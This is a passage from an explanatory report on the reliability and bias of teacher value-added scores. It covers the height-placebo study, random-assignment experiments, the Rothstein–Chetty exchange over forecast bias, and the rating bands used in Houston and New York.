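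Schochet and Chiang's overall error rates, which cover all teachers, were much lower, at between 10 and 20 per cent. The higher rates apply to a teacher exactly at the average, who is the adequate teacher most likely to be flagged by mistake. With the one-year cut-off just described, a teacher whose true effect is one standard error above the average would fall below the cut-off only about 8 per cent of the time, and an outstanding teacher hardly ever would. Including these teachers brings the overall rate down. Both sets of figures are correct, so critics and defenders of the scores can each quote accurate figures. Most teachers are near the middle of the profession, and their risk is closer to the higher figure.

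### Teachers who appeared to make children taller

Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, applied value-added models to pupils' height, which teachers cannot change. They used records of more than 360,000 New York City pupils in fourth and fifth grade between 2007 and 2010, the same kind of records that New York's education department had used to score its teachers. School staff, usually the physical education teacher, measured each child's height every year for a fitness programme.

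The researchers used height in place of the test score and otherwise followed the usual steps, including shrinkage. They predicted each child's height from the previous year's height, together with age, sex, ethnicity, family income, disability and the number of days between the two measurements.

A fourth-grade teacher one standard deviation above the average appeared to add 0.22 standard deviations to pupils' height, or about two-thirds of an inch, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for English. The height effect was still about 0.17 when teachers were compared only with others in the same school. A similar pattern appeared in a national sample of young children measured by trained assessors, so careless measuring in New York is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

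An obvious possible explanation was that schools did not assign students to teachers at random. If some teachers always received children who were about to grow taller, a model could credit those teachers with the growth, and it might make the same mistake with test scores. Bitler and colleagues checked whether classes in the same school differed in the previous year's mathematics scores or heights by more than chance would allow. They found such differences in mathematics in more than 60 per cent of schools, but in height in only 10 or 11 per cent. Chance alone would produce them in about 5 per cent.

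A teacher who seemed to make children taller one year was no more likely than other teachers to do so the next. The year-to-year correlations in teachers' height effects were between −0.17 and 0, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for mathematics. Teachers with large height effects did not generally have large effects on test scores, although one version of the model produced correlations of 0.20 and 0.09 between height and mathematics effects, which the researchers could not explain.

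To see how much chance alone could produce, Bitler and colleagues randomly shuffled the pupils among the teachers 499 times and recalculated the effects each time. The shuffled classes produced height effects of about 0.05, compared with 0.22 in the real classes. Something was therefore affecting whole classes at once and disappearing by the next year. A scale set slightly wrong on the day of measurement would have this effect, though the study did not identify a cause.

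This is the middle term of the sum, the change specific to the year. When the researchers used several years of classes to separate it from the lasting effect, teachers' estimated effect on height was zero in two versions of the model and no larger than in the random shuffles in a third. The estimated effects on mathematics and English also shrank, to between 0.09 and 0.20, but did not disappear.

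Bitler and colleagues therefore blame noise more than sorting. They do not rule out sorting, because a school could group children differently each year in ways that the records do not show. Their results also weaken the case that yearly changes in teachers' scores are mostly real changes in teaching. Yearly changes in teachers' scores for student height cannot come from teaching, and a one-year model cannot distinguish changes of that kind from a teacher's good or bad year.

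Ordinary shrinkage does not solve the problem because, in a one-year model, it accounts only for sampling error. In the example class, it would use the weight of 0.69 when the right one was 0.48. The better model needs data from several years of classes. Bitler and colleagues say school systems rarely use it, partly because they want a score that responds to what a teacher did this year.

### Other jobs and classroom visits are noisy too

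Defenders of value-added scores reply that performance in most jobs fluctuates. McCaffrey and colleagues collected studies of other occupations to make the comparison:

| Workers | Measure | Time between measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing machine operators | Piece-rate earnings | 1 week | 0.92 |
| Sewing machine operators | Piece-rate earnings | 23 weeks | 0.55 |
| Insurance salespeople | Value of policies sold | 1 month | 0.22–0.63 |
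| University teachers | Students' ratings | 1 semester | 0.38–0.72 |
| Baseball hitters | Batting average | 1 year | 0.32–0.48 |

Because teachers' scores fall within this range, and employers pay salespeople and athletes by results, McCaffrey and colleagues inferred that value-added scores might be steady enough to support performance pay for teachers.

The comparison with insurance sales shows that a correlation of 0.4 does not mean something is peculiarly wrong with measuring teachers. But the comparison is limited, because a salesperson's figure is the output itself, while a teacher's score is an estimate of it. An insurance company that pays commission on a lucky month has still received the sales, but a school district that pays a bonus for a lucky score has received nothing extra.

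Classroom observation, the main alternative to test-based scores, also produces inconsistent ratings. Shanker Blog's *Value-Added Versus Observations, Part One* (2012) reports that a large study funded by the Gates Foundation found that ratings varied widely between lessons and between observers, even after extensive training. A separate study in Chicago found that principals and other observers gave different ratings. The Gates team recommended observing each teacher at least four times.

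Averaging several classroom observations gives a more reliable rating. If one lesson's rating had a reliability of 0.30, the average of four would have a reliability of 0.63, as long as the errors were unrelated. Four visits from the same principal help less, because a principal who is too generous will be too generous every time. A school can collect four observations in a few months, while a second value-added score takes another year. But observations take up administrators' time. Tennessee required four a year, or six for teachers on probation, and Shanker Blog mentions reports that they were dominating administrators' work.

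### One noisy year and a whole career

Staiger and Kane argue that critics have been looking at the wrong correlation. A district deciding whether to keep a teacher wants to know how this year's score relates to the rest of the teacher's career. The correlation with next year's score understates that relationship because next year's score is also noisy. If noise is unrelated from year to year, the correlation between a single year's score and the teacher's lasting effect is the square root of the year-to-year correlation, so a year-to-year correlation of 0.36 implies a year-to-career correlation of 0.6.

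They tested this in three large, unnamed school districts with six to nine years of scores for each teacher. The year-to-year correlation in mathematics was 0.42, 0.62 and 0.47, so the predicted correlation with career averages was 0.65, 0.78 and 0.69. The observed correlations were 0.65, 0.78 and 0.70. The observed correlations in English were lower, between 0.55 and 0.71.

These correlations somewhat overstate how well one year's score predicts a teacher's career average. Each average includes the year used to predict it, and the data cover only teachers with at least six years of scores, which excludes those who left early. A cleaner test in the same study used new teachers' first-year scores to predict their results in their third and fourth years. In one district, mathematics teachers who had started in the top quarter later scored 0.14 standard deviations above average, and those who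 had started in the bottom quarter scored 0.14 below. Ranking them on two years of data widened the gap from 0.28 to 0.35. The gaps were smaller in English and in the other district with enough new teachers to study. Still, one year's score clearly helped predict later results.

It also misplaced many teachers. In the first district, 55 per cent of the mathematics teachers who were in the bottom quarter in a single year were also there over their careers. Another 18 per cent turned out to be above average, including 5 per cent in the top quarter. Mistakes were rarer among the 3 per cent with the lowest scores. Between 2 and 12 per cent of them proved to be above average, depending on the district and subject.

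Staiger and Kane think a school should accept such mistakes because it is always choosing between a low-scoring teacher and a replacement. A teacher in the bottom quarter after one year has a 1 to 8 per cent chance of ending up in the top quarter, compared with 25 per cent for an unknown replacement. To Staiger and Kane, even a novice looks like the better choice. An average novice's pupils fall 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations behind in the first year, but the novice catches up with other teachers within two or three years, whereas the bottom-quarter teacher's expected career effect is about −0.10 standard deviations.

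For this reason, Staiger and Kane reject the kind of statistical test that Schochet and Chiang modelled, which treats a teacher as average until there is strong evidence otherwise. A teacher at the 10th percentile after one year would usually pass that test, yet more than three-quarters of such teachers ended up with career scores below a typical novice's. Staiger and Kane add that keeping a poor teacher mostly harms pupils, and that a tenure decision can prolong the harm for decades.

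Schochet and Chiang mostly agree with Staiger and Kane about the noise, but not about which mistake matters more. Schochet and Chiang count how often a system misjudges a teacher, while Staiger and Kane count how often it leaves pupils with the worse of two teachers. Staiger and Kane's approach depends on a steady supply of replacements as good as past ones, and that supply will get worse if capable people avoid a job in which one unlucky year can end a career. Their approach also assumes that, apart from noise, the score fairly measures what pupils gain from a teacher.

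The likely size of the benefit is also disputed. McCaffrey and colleagues calculated what would happen if a district kept only the top three-fifths of its teachers. If the district knew each teacher's lasting effect exactly, the average effect would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations of pupils' scores. With one year of value-added scores, elementary schools would lose 47 per cent of that gain and middle schools 38 per cent. With two years, they would lose about a third and a quarter respectively. These figures imply that lasting effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.06, less than half of what the gap between new teachers in Staiger and Kane's district suggests. If the lower figure, from Florida, is nearer the truth, dismissing two-fifths of the teachers would achieve little even with perfect scores.

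Loeb and Candelaria draw a more cautious conclusion from the same research. They recommend using at least two years of data, considering other evidence alongside the scores, and making relatively low-stakes decisions that a district can reconsider after the next year's results.

A second year of scores helps only with errors that change from year to year. McCaffrey and colleagues expected bias to be a greater concern than instability once districts used two-year averages. In their data, lasting differences between teachers were so small that even a slight advantage in the pupils a teacher was regularly assigned could have a large effect on the score.

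## Whether the scores favour teachers of some pupils over others

To separate good teaching from favourable pupils, the economist Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, splits a class's average gap between actual and predicted results into four parts:

**average gap = true effect + lasting sorting + one-year sorting + noise**

Lasting sorting is the unmeasured advantage or disadvantage of the pupils a teacher receives year after year. For example, a teacher known for calming hyperactive children may get several of them every September. One-year sorting happens when a school forms uneven classes but assigns them to teachers differently each year. Averaging a teacher's scores over several years reduces the effects of one-year sorting and noise, but not of lasting sorting.

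Lasting sorting even makes scores steadier. In the earlier example with a year-to-year correlation of 0.48, teachers' lasting effects had a variance of 0.0225 out of a total of 0.0469. Suppose lasting sorting adds a variance of 0.0045, a fifth of that of the true effects. The correlation becomes:

**0.0270 ÷ 0.0514 = 0.53**

The scores now look more reliable, although they have become less fair.

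Schools do sort pupils among teachers. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) found that in six large districts some teachers got the strongest or weakest pupils in their school every year. Lasting differences between teachers in the same school, measured by their pupils' earlier test scores, had a standard deviation of 0.30 to 0.44. A model can allow for this sorting because it shows up in the earlier scores. The dispute is about sorting on things those scores don't capture, such as a child's motivation or a family crisis that only the principal knows about.

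### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade results

A fifth-grade teacher cannot change what a child learned in fourth grade. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, Rothstein (2008) used this fact to test whether schools assign pupils to teachers more or less at random. Rothstein found that knowing who taught a child in fifth grade helped predict the child's fourth-grade results, which would not happen if schools assigned pupils that way.

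A model that uses only last year's score ignores the rest of a child's history. One pupil may have scored 70 two years running, while another jumped from 55 to 70. The model predicts the same result for both, but part of a sudden jump is usually luck, so the second pupil is likely to fall back. If a principal regularly gives one teacher the children who have just jumped, that teacher's score will be too low.

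The test detects sorting but does not measure how much the sorting biases the scores. Rothstein's simulations left open anything from no lasting sorting to lasting sorting whose variance is two-thirds that of teachers' true effects.

### Assigning classes at random

An experiment can measure how biased the scores are. Researchers calculate teachers' scores from ordinary years, then assign classes to the same teachers at random and see whether the scores predict the results. If one teacher's score is 0.10 higher than a colleague's, that teacher's pupils should finish 0.10 higher on average. Researchers usually summarise the results as a slope, which is the actual difference divided by the predicted one. A slope of 1 means the scores are right on average. A slope of 0.85 means the real differences are only 85 per cent as large as the scores imply, and economists call the 15 per cent shortfall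 forecast bias.

Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, ran a random-assignment experiment in Los Angeles with 78 pairs of elementary classes and 3,194 pupils. For each pair, the principal drew up two class lists that they would be equally happy to give to either teacher. The district's central office then decided at random whether to swap the lists. The principals of another 19 pairs withdrew on the day, but the office had swapped ten of those pairs and left nine unchanged, so the withdrawals probably did not distort the result.

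Kane and Staiger had scored the teachers in seven ways, using four earlier years of data. Raw class averages gave slopes of 0.51 in mathematics and 0.42 in English, so they made the differences between teachers look about twice as large as they were. Every version that took account of pupils' earlier scores had a slope statistically indistinguishable from 1. The best version accounted for just over half of the variation among teachers in the experiment.

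The experiment also showed that about half of a teacher's effect on test scores disappeared in each following year. That contradicts the layered EVAAS model's assumption that effects carry forward in full. If a class gained 0.20 from an excellent third-grade teacher, an average fourth-grade teacher who took it over would appear to have lowered the pupils' scores by 0.10.

The sample was small and unusual. The teachers had 15.6 years' experience on average, compared with 10.5 for others in their schools, because the researchers started from a list of applicants for a national teaching certificate. Principals also had to agree to swap the classes, which probably excluded classes built around one teacher's special skills.

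Kane and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the Gates Foundation-funded Measures of Effective Teaching project. They randomly assigned classes to 1,181 teachers in grades four to eight in Charlotte, Dallas, Denver, Memphis, New York and Hillsborough County, Florida. Their predictions combined value-added scores with lesson observations and pupil surveys from the previous year. The slope was 0.955, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.20. It was 1.04 in mathematics and 0.70 in English, but the English interval, from 0.28 to 1.11, was too wide to support a firm conclusion.

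By the end of the year, the share of pupils still with the teacher they had been randomly assigned ranged from 27 per cent in Memphis to 66 per cent in Dallas. Kane and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the effect of assignment on pupils' results by its effect on the score of the teacher they actually had. If being assigned a teacher who scored one unit higher raised a child's results by 0.3 and the score of the child's actual teacher by only 0.3, the slope would be 0.3 ÷ 0.3, or 1. The method is sound because both effects come from random assignment, but it describes only the classes that followed the assignment.

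Without any adjustment for pupils' earlier results or characteristics, the slope fell to 0.23. With the adjustment but without shrinkage, it was 0.43, so the differences between teachers' scores were more than twice as large as the differences teachers made to pupils' results. Kane and colleagues note that many states and districts do not shrink scores in this way.

The experiment compared teachers only with others in the same school, grade and subject, so it provides no evidence on whether a teacher in a poor neighbourhood and one in a rich suburb get comparable scores. Districts routinely compare such teachers.

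### A million children and the teachers who moved

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) looked for a naturally occurring substitute for random assignment. They linked New York City school records to tax records for more than a million children and used two tests.

The tax records contained facts that value-added models lack, including parents' income, retirement savings and the mother's age at the child's birth. Chetty and colleagues used these facts to predict each child's test score, then checked whether teachers with high value-added scores taught children with higher predicted scores. Children from richer families had teachers with slightly higher value-added scores, but the connection disappeared once the model controlled for the previous year's test score. Leaving out the parents' characteristics caused a forecast bias of at most 0.3 per cent,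 and leaving out test scores from two years earlier, which address the sudden jumps described above, caused a bias of at most 2.6 per cent.

The other test relied on teachers changing schools or grades. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade teachers with equal-sized classes, and a teacher with a score of −0.15 replaces one with a score of +0.15. The average score of the grade's teachers falls by 0.10, so if the scores are right, the next year's fourth-graders should do 0.10 worse than the previous year's. Because the comparison covers the whole grade, how the principal assigns children to classrooms does not affect it.

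Pupils' test results changed almost exactly as the teachers' scores predicted. Forecast bias was 2.6 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 9.1 per cent. Bias was 5 per cent in a simpler model that used only each pupil's own earlier test scores, and more than 40 per cent in models that left out earlier test scores.

The method assumes that changes in a grade's teachers are unrelated to changes in its pupils. That seems reasonable from one year to the next, because few families change schools when a single teacher leaves. The assumption would fail if, for example, a gentrifying neighbourhood attracted both stronger pupils and higher-scoring teachers in the same year.

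### The 2017 exchange

Rothstein tested that assumption with fifteen years of records from North Carolina. Rothstein first reproduced Chetty and colleagues' result using their computer programs, with a slope of 1.03 compared with 0.96 in the matching New York analysis. Rothstein called the similarity between two such different places remarkable.

Researchers next ran a version of the 2008 test. When the average score of a grade's teachers rises from one year to the next, the new pupils' results from before those teachers taught them should not rise too. In North Carolina they did, with a slope of 0.14 instead of the expected 0. Researchers found the same pattern in New York and Los Angeles.

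Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing teachers. Chetty and colleagues predicted a teacher's effect in one year from results in other years, so they could not score people who taught for only one year and left them out, along with their pupils. If an excellent one-year teacher has the strongest class in the grade, leaving out that teacher and class lowers both the grade's average teacher score and its average test result, which makes the scores look more accurate than they are.

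Rothstein's alternative was to include these teachers and treat them as average. The choice affects the slope more than anything else in the dispute:

| Treatment of teachers without a score | New York | North Carolina | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them and their pupils out | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Use only grades where every teacher has a score | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| Include them as average teachers | 0.88 | 0.94 | not given |

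After further adjustments for changes in pupils' preparation, Rothstein's preferred slope was about 0.85. He concluded that the variance of the bias from lasting sorting of pupils is perhaps 10 to 35 per cent as large as the variance of teachers' true effects.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, replied that treating unknown teachers as average creates its own error. Teachers in the same school tend to have similar scores, with a correlation of about 0.2. If a teacher at −0.15 leaves, the best guess for an unknown replacement is 0.2 × −0.15, or −0.03, so the expected improvement is 0.12. Counting the replacement as 0 raises the predicted improvement to 0.15. The slope of actual on predicted improvement is then 0.12 ÷ 0.15, or 0.8, even though nothing is wrong with the scores. Only some teachers lack scores, so the real effect is smaller. In a simulation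 with a true slope of 1 and a fifth of teachers missing, the estimated slope was about 0.93.

They also argued that Rothstein's test rejects valid research designs. In their example, a school's mathematics lessons happen to match the state test unusually well in 1993, so everyone's results rise for that year only. This raises the score of a fifth-grade teacher who was there in 1993. That teacher leaves after 1994, and the replacement comes from a school that had no such rise, so the average score of the fifth-grade teachers falls between 1994 and 1995. Their pupils' fourth-grade results also fall, because the 1994 class took the fourth-grade test in 1993 and the 1995 class took it in 1994. Rothstein's test would indicate a problem, although the two classes are equally able.

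In a simulation with such school-wide luck but no sorting, the test produced a slope of 0.138, close to the 0.144 Rothstein found in North Carolina. In the New York data, leaving out teachers who had switched grades within a school reduced the corresponding figure from 0.171 to 0.031, while the main slope stayed at 0.97. If real differences between pupils had caused the pattern, the main slope should have fallen.

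Rothstein had anticipated part of this reply. To keep luck on earlier tests out of the comparison, Rothstein also repeated it using only characteristics such as ethnicity, disability and eligibility for free school lunches. The slope was small but clearly above zero, at 0.035, but it fell to 0.001 once the analysis included every classroom. Chetty and colleagues had also found nothing similar with parents' income in New York. Together, these results are better evidence for Rothstein's complaint about the missing classrooms in North Carolina than for a general failure of the method.

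The evidence on the slope favours Chetty and colleagues, though not completely. The cleanest comparison uses the grades with full data, where the slopes are close to 1 in all three places. Rothstein objects that these estimates are imprecise and use a less demanding version of the model. Rothstein's own estimates ranged from 0.83 to 0.90 with every classroom included. Adding back the 0.07 lost in the simulation because of how missing teachers were treated would raise these estimates to roughly 0.90 to 0.97.

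Rothstein called the teacher-move method a major advance, accepted that the bias was "not as large as might have been feared", and acknowledged that every way of handling the missing teachers needs untestable assumptions. Chetty and colleagues accepted that discrediting Rothstein's test does not prove their own design valid. They also pointed out that, even by Rothstein's figures, at least 86 per cent of the differences between teachers' scores reflect real effects. They thought the difference between 86 and 96 per cent hardly mattered for deciding whether the scores could help pupils.

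The researchers had also taken sides in court. Chetty was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Vergara v. California*, a case about teachers' job protections, and Rothstein testified for the defence. Houston's school district hired Friedman as an expert when its teachers sued over their scores.

### Right on average and wrong for one teacher

If ten teachers all score +0.10, and five of them truly add 0.18 while the other five add 0.02, the scores predict the group's average exactly but are off by 0.08 for each teacher.

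The slope therefore cannot show whether scores are fair to individuals. Let T be the variance of teachers' true effects, S the variance of lasting sorting, and C the covariance between them, which is negative if better teachers tend to get harder pupils. After shrinkage has dealt with the noise, Rothstein's formula is:

**slope = (T + C) ÷ (T + S + 2C)**

If sorting is unrelated to how good teachers are, C is 0. A slope of 0.85 then means that S is 18 per cent of T, because 1 ÷ 1.18 is 0.85, and a slope of 0.90 means that S is 11 per cent of T. But principals may give their most difficult pupils to their best teachers. Rothstein cites a study by Horváth that found a correlation of −0.3 between teachers' effects and sorting in North Carolina. With that correlation, a slope of 0.85 means that S is about 32 per cent of T.

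With the same correlation, the scores can be somewhat unfair even when the slope is exactly 1. If S is 9 per cent of T, then C is −0.09 × T, and the slope is 0.91 ÷ 0.91, or 1. Good teachers lose points for taking hard classes, which offsets the exaggeration elsewhere, so the predictions are right on average even though some teachers score too high and others too low.

Chetty and colleagues agree on this point. They wrote that their method does not estimate the error for individual teachers, which could be even larger than Rothstein suggested, and that researchers should measure it directly. Their evidence shows how much pupils would gain if a school system selected teachers by score, but not whether a particular class made a teacher's score too low.

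Rothstein estimated how often sorting would lead a district to mislabel teachers as being in the bottom tenth. With a slope of 0.85 and no noise, more than a quarter of the teachers scored in the bottom tenth would not belong there. With a correlation of −0.3, more than a third would not. Nearly half would be mislabelled if the scores were three-year averages with realistic noise, even without that correlation. Noise alone would mislabel about 42 per cent on the same assumptions, so sorting adds only about six percentage points. But lasting sorting keeps harming the same teachers, unlike noise, which affects different ones each time.

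Teachers could protect themselves by refusing classes that lower their scores. Rothstein warns that this would leave pupils with less suitable teachers and cancel some of the benefit of evaluation.

### English learners, small classes and test ceilings

The research often left out the pupils most likely to make a class unusual. Many teachers of English learners and special-education pupils could not take part in the Gates-funded experiment because those pupils needed a teacher with a particular certificate. English learners made up 20 per cent of the pupils of teachers in the experiment, compared with 43 per cent in the same districts' other schools, and special-education pupils made up 9 per cent compared with 17 per cent. In Denver, some schools had only one or two teachers in a grade certified to teach Spanish-speaking pupils, so they could not follow the random assignment. The finding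 that scores are right on average is therefore weak evidence about the scores of a teacher who specialises in children learning English.

Small classes were also underrepresented. Rothstein excluded special-education classes and classes with fewer than ten pupils. Kane and Staiger left out classes where more than a fifth of the pupils were in special education. Sorting can do more harm in a small class because each child counts for more. A pupil who finishes one standard deviation below the prediction because of trouble at home lowers the average by 0.04 standard deviations in a class of 25 and by 0.125 in a class of eight. Shrinkage reduces the harm but cannot remove it if the same teacher gets such a pupil every year.

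Test ceilings can lower the scores of teachers with the strongest pupils. If a test has a maximum of 100 points and the average pupil gains 6 points a year, a simple gain-score model predicts 103 for a child who scored 97 last year. Even a perfect score would then fall 3 points below the prediction. More flexible models avoid this by comparing the child with others who scored 97. The models in the 2017 exchange use a curve instead of a straight line to relate earlier scores to later ones, which serves the same purpose.

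Even a flexible model cannot detect learning that the test does not measure. If pupils who scored 97 out of 100 usually score 98 the next year, each pupil can beat the expected score by at most 2 points, but a few careless mistakes can put a pupil much further below it. An excellent teacher of such a class will therefore tend to look average. In Sheri Lederman's case, the New York court found convincing evidence of bias against teachers of very high-scoring and very low-scoring pupils.

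### What the scores predict about pupils' later lives

The study that linked high-scoring teachers to pupils' better adult outcomes was a companion to Chetty and colleagues' work on bias and used the same New York school and tax records. Pupils of a teacher one standard deviation above average were 0.82 percentage points more likely to be in college at 20, or about one extra college student for every five classes of 25. At 28, they earned about $350 a year more. The effect on college was almost the same, at 0.86 points, when the researchers estimated it from teachers' moves instead of statistical comparisons of classes.

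A teacher's effect on test scores fades quickly, but Chetty and colleagues point to other research in which the benefits of good schooling faded from later test results and then reappeared in adult life. Skills or habits that the tests do not measure may explain this.

Rothstein's North Carolina data did not include adult earnings, so Rothstein used high school outcomes instead. Pupils of a teacher one standard deviation above the average were 0.34 percentage points more likely to graduate and 0.60 points more likely to plan to go to college. Further adjustment for differences between the teachers' pupils reduced these figures by about 30 per cent. When Rothstein used teachers' moves and took account of pupils' earlier scores, none of the effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. Rothstein concluded that there was no strong basis for claims about long-run effects.

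Chetty and colleagues replied that these adjustments wrongly attribute some of teachers' influence to pupils' characteristics. In their simulation, Rothstein's method estimated a teacher's effect on earnings at $75 when the true effect was $100. They conceded that their own statistical comparison of classes depends on "a very strong assumption", so they had also used teachers' moves.

The North Carolina data are too imprecise to settle the question. The estimate for college plans was 0.41 points with a standard error of 0.24, which gives a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 0.88. That range includes zero and the New York estimate. The New York evidence is stronger, but it comes from one city and is also subject to the method's uncertainties.

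A school system also cannot avoid the problem by rating teachers on pupils' adult success. It would have to wait two decades for the results, and Chetty and colleagues found that the sorting of pupils among teachers biased their direct estimates of individual teachers' effects on earnings. Family background affects adult income more than it affects one year's progress in mathematics, so its influence is harder to remove from earnings estimates. Chetty and colleagues also acknowledge that a teacher's effect on test scores is only one component of the effect on earnings.

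Blazar (2016) observes in *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors through Random Assignment* that the debate about bias has focused on test scores and lesson observations. The Gates-funded experiment offers some evidence on other outcomes. When a teacher's measures predicted a gain of 0.10 standard deviations on the state test, pupils gained about 0.07 on separate tests that asked them to explain mathematical ideas or write about what they had read, and their reported enjoyment of the class rose by about 0.08. Kane and colleagues had these results for only 60 per cent of the pupils because they could not collect them from children who had left the project's classrooms.

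## How a score became a rating

Before a school district could act on low value-added scores, it had to decide which scores counted as low. Houston's school district introduced a new appraisal system in 2011–12, partly to inform staffing decisions, according to its *Teacher Appraisal and Development System End of Year Report, 2013–2014*. For teachers of tested subjects, the system turned each year's EVAAS score into one of five ratings.

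### Houston's five bands

The system divided a teacher's score by its standard error. The result, which Houston called the Teacher Gain Index, measures how far a teacher is from average in units of chance error. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) lists the bands:

| Score ÷ standard error | Rating |
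|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

The example class of 25 pupils had an average gap of −0.25 and a standard error of 0.10 before shrinkage. The ratio is −2.5, so the teacher is "well below". But that standard error leaves out class-wide shocks. If these have a standard deviation of 0.12, as in the earlier example, the standard error becomes:

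**√(0.10² + 0.12²) = 0.156**

The ratio is then −1.6, and the same teacher with the same results is only "below".

The ratio also depends on the number of pupils. A teacher with 25 pupils and a score of −0.12 has a ratio of −1.2. A colleague with the same score and 75 pupils has a standard error of 0.058 and a ratio of −2.1. Houston described pupils in the lowest band as having fallen substantially short of expected growth, but these two classes fell short by the same amount, and their ratios differ only because the district was more certain about the larger class.

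Rothstein, an expert witness for the teachers, pointed out that ratios of −1.99 and −2.01 are not meaningfully different, although they lead to different ratings. Suppose a test has 50 questions and pupils' results have a standard deviation of 10 questions. If one pupil in a class of 25 gets one more question wrong, the class average falls by 0.004 standard deviations and the ratio falls by 0.04, which is enough to move a teacher from −1.99 to −2.03.

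Any cut-off creates a boundary of this kind, including the pass mark in a driving test, but the harm depends on what happens to people just below it. In 2012 Houston added low value-added results to its list of reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of its ineffective teachers, which the school board defined as those with a value-added result of −2 or lower. The district fell well short, with only 20 to 25 per cent of this group leaving each year between 2011 and 2014, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

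### How often chance alone produces the lowest rating

For a teacher who is exactly average, any ratio other than 0 comes from chance. On a bell curve, a ratio falls below −2 about 2.3 per cent of the time, so about 23 of every 1,000 average teachers would be wrongly placed in the lowest band each year. The chance of avoiding that band five years in a row is 0.977⁵, or 0.89, so an average teacher has about an 11 per cent chance of landing there at least once in five years.

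This calculation assumes that the standard error includes every source of chance, that the teacher's pupils do not bias the score, and that errors in different years are unrelated. The first two assumptions probably make the system look more reliable than it is. If the reported standard error is 0.10 but class-wide shocks raise the true one to 0.156, an average teacher has about a 10 per cent chance of falling below −2 in any year and a 41 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five years. If the standard error is correct but the teacher's pupils have an unmeasured disadvantage of 0.05 every year, the risk is about 7 per cent a year and 29 per cent over five years.

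The third assumption matters because EVAAS uses several years of pupils' results together, so the errors in one year's score could be linked to the errors in the next. Fewer average teachers would then receive the lowest rating at some point, but those who did would be more likely to receive it again. A district that treated a second low rating as independent confirmation of the first would be overconfident.

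These rates are much lower than Schochet and Chiang's 35 per cent because they modelled a cut-off much closer to the average. But Houston's lower cut-off missed many weak teachers. With 25 pupils, a teacher whose true effect is −0.15, one standard deviation below average, would typically have a ratio of −1.5 and would fall below −2 only 31 per cent of the time.

Staiger and Kane reject tests of statistical significance as too lenient. They found that even a typical teacher in the lowest 1 per cent after one year was not statistically distinguishable from average, yet almost three-quarters of that group had career effects worse than −0.25, roughly a year of schooling. Among teachers in the lowest tenth, between 5 and 17 per cent had above-average careers, depending on the district and subject, so dismissing the whole tenth would mean dismissing those teachers by mistake.

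### New York's nearly constant shares

New York rated teachers by comparing them with one another. It calculated each pupil's growth percentile, averaged the percentiles for each teacher, and converted the average into a score from 0 to 20 and a rating. In *Matter of Lederman v King*, the judge summarised an affidavit by Aaron Pallas, a professor at Columbia University (McDonough, 2016). Pallas said the system predetermined the share of teachers who received each rating: 7 per cent "highly effective", 77 per cent "effective", 9 per cent "developing" and 7 per cent "ineffective". He argued that these shares would stay the same even if pupils' performance rose or fell dramatically.

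New York set its rating cut-offs by distance from the state average rather than by explicit quotas, according to the State Education Department's *2016/17 Growth Model for Educator Evaluation Technical Report*. A teacher more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average was a candidate for "ineffective", one between 1 and 1.5 below for "developing", and one at least 1.5 above for "highly effective". On a perfect bell curve, those groups would contain 6.7, 9.2 and 6.7 per cent of teachers, with 77.5 per cent left in the middle, which matches Pallas's figures.

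The cut-offs move with the average, so if pupils generally learned more, about as many teachers would still be rated "ineffective". The New York State Education Department's *Composite Scores 2012-13* shows that 6 per cent of teachers were rated "ineffective" both before and after the state introduced new tests in 2012–13.

The state weakened the guarantee by also calculating a 95 per cent confidence range for each teacher. In 2016/17, when the average score was 51, a teacher scoring below 35 was rated "ineffective" only if the top of the range was below 43. A teacher with an average percentile of 34 and a standard error of 4 has a range that ends at about 42, and is rated "ineffective". With a standard error of 5, the range ends at about 44 and the rating is "developing".

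If all the differences between teachers were due to chance, only about 3 in 1,000 would fail both steps. In 2016/17, 22 per cent of teachers were significantly below the average, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected by chance, so the steady supply of "ineffective" teachers came from real differences between classes. But a class can differ from the average because of a one-year shock or lasting sorting of pupils. The state calculated the confidence range from the spread of pupils' results within the class, so the range does not allow for either.

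The cut-offs keep the shares nearly identical, and would do so even if individual teachers swapped places every year. The advocacy group StudentsFirstNY, in its *SFNY Statement on Historic Teacher Evaluation Results*, took the constant shares as evidence that test-based ratings were "the most consistent measure". But many teachers did change places. In an affidavit in the Lederman case, the school principal Carol Burris said that about a third of teachers' growth ratings changed by a whole category between years. Lederman's own rating went from "effective" to "ineffective" and back to "effective" in three years.

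The points exaggerated small differences among the lowest-rated teachers. Under the 2016/17 rules, "ineffective" covered 13 of the 21 possible point values, and the state spread the few teachers in that category evenly across them. A teacher with an average percentile of 33 got 11 points and one with 23 got 1 point, while every teacher between 48 and 54 got 16 points.

### Why some districts prefer a fixed distribution

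Ranking teachers against one another is a way to correct for differences in test difficulty. If 60 per cent of kindergarten pupils meet a reading target and 30 per cent of older pupils meet an algebra target, the algebra target may be harder rather than the teaching worse. Houston stopped using EVAAS in 2016 but has since adopted a system that ranks teachers explicitly. The Houston Independent School District (2025) guidebook for 2025–26 justifies the ranking as a way to make points equally hard to earn in every grade and subject.

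Houston's target distribution places 3 per cent of teachers in the "unsatisfactory" level, 37 per cent in two "progressing" levels, 52 per cent in two "proficient" levels and 8 per cent in two "exemplary" levels. For the first two years the district leaves the top level empty. These are quotas, unlike New York's cut-offs, so nobody's level would change if every teacher's total rose by 10 points.

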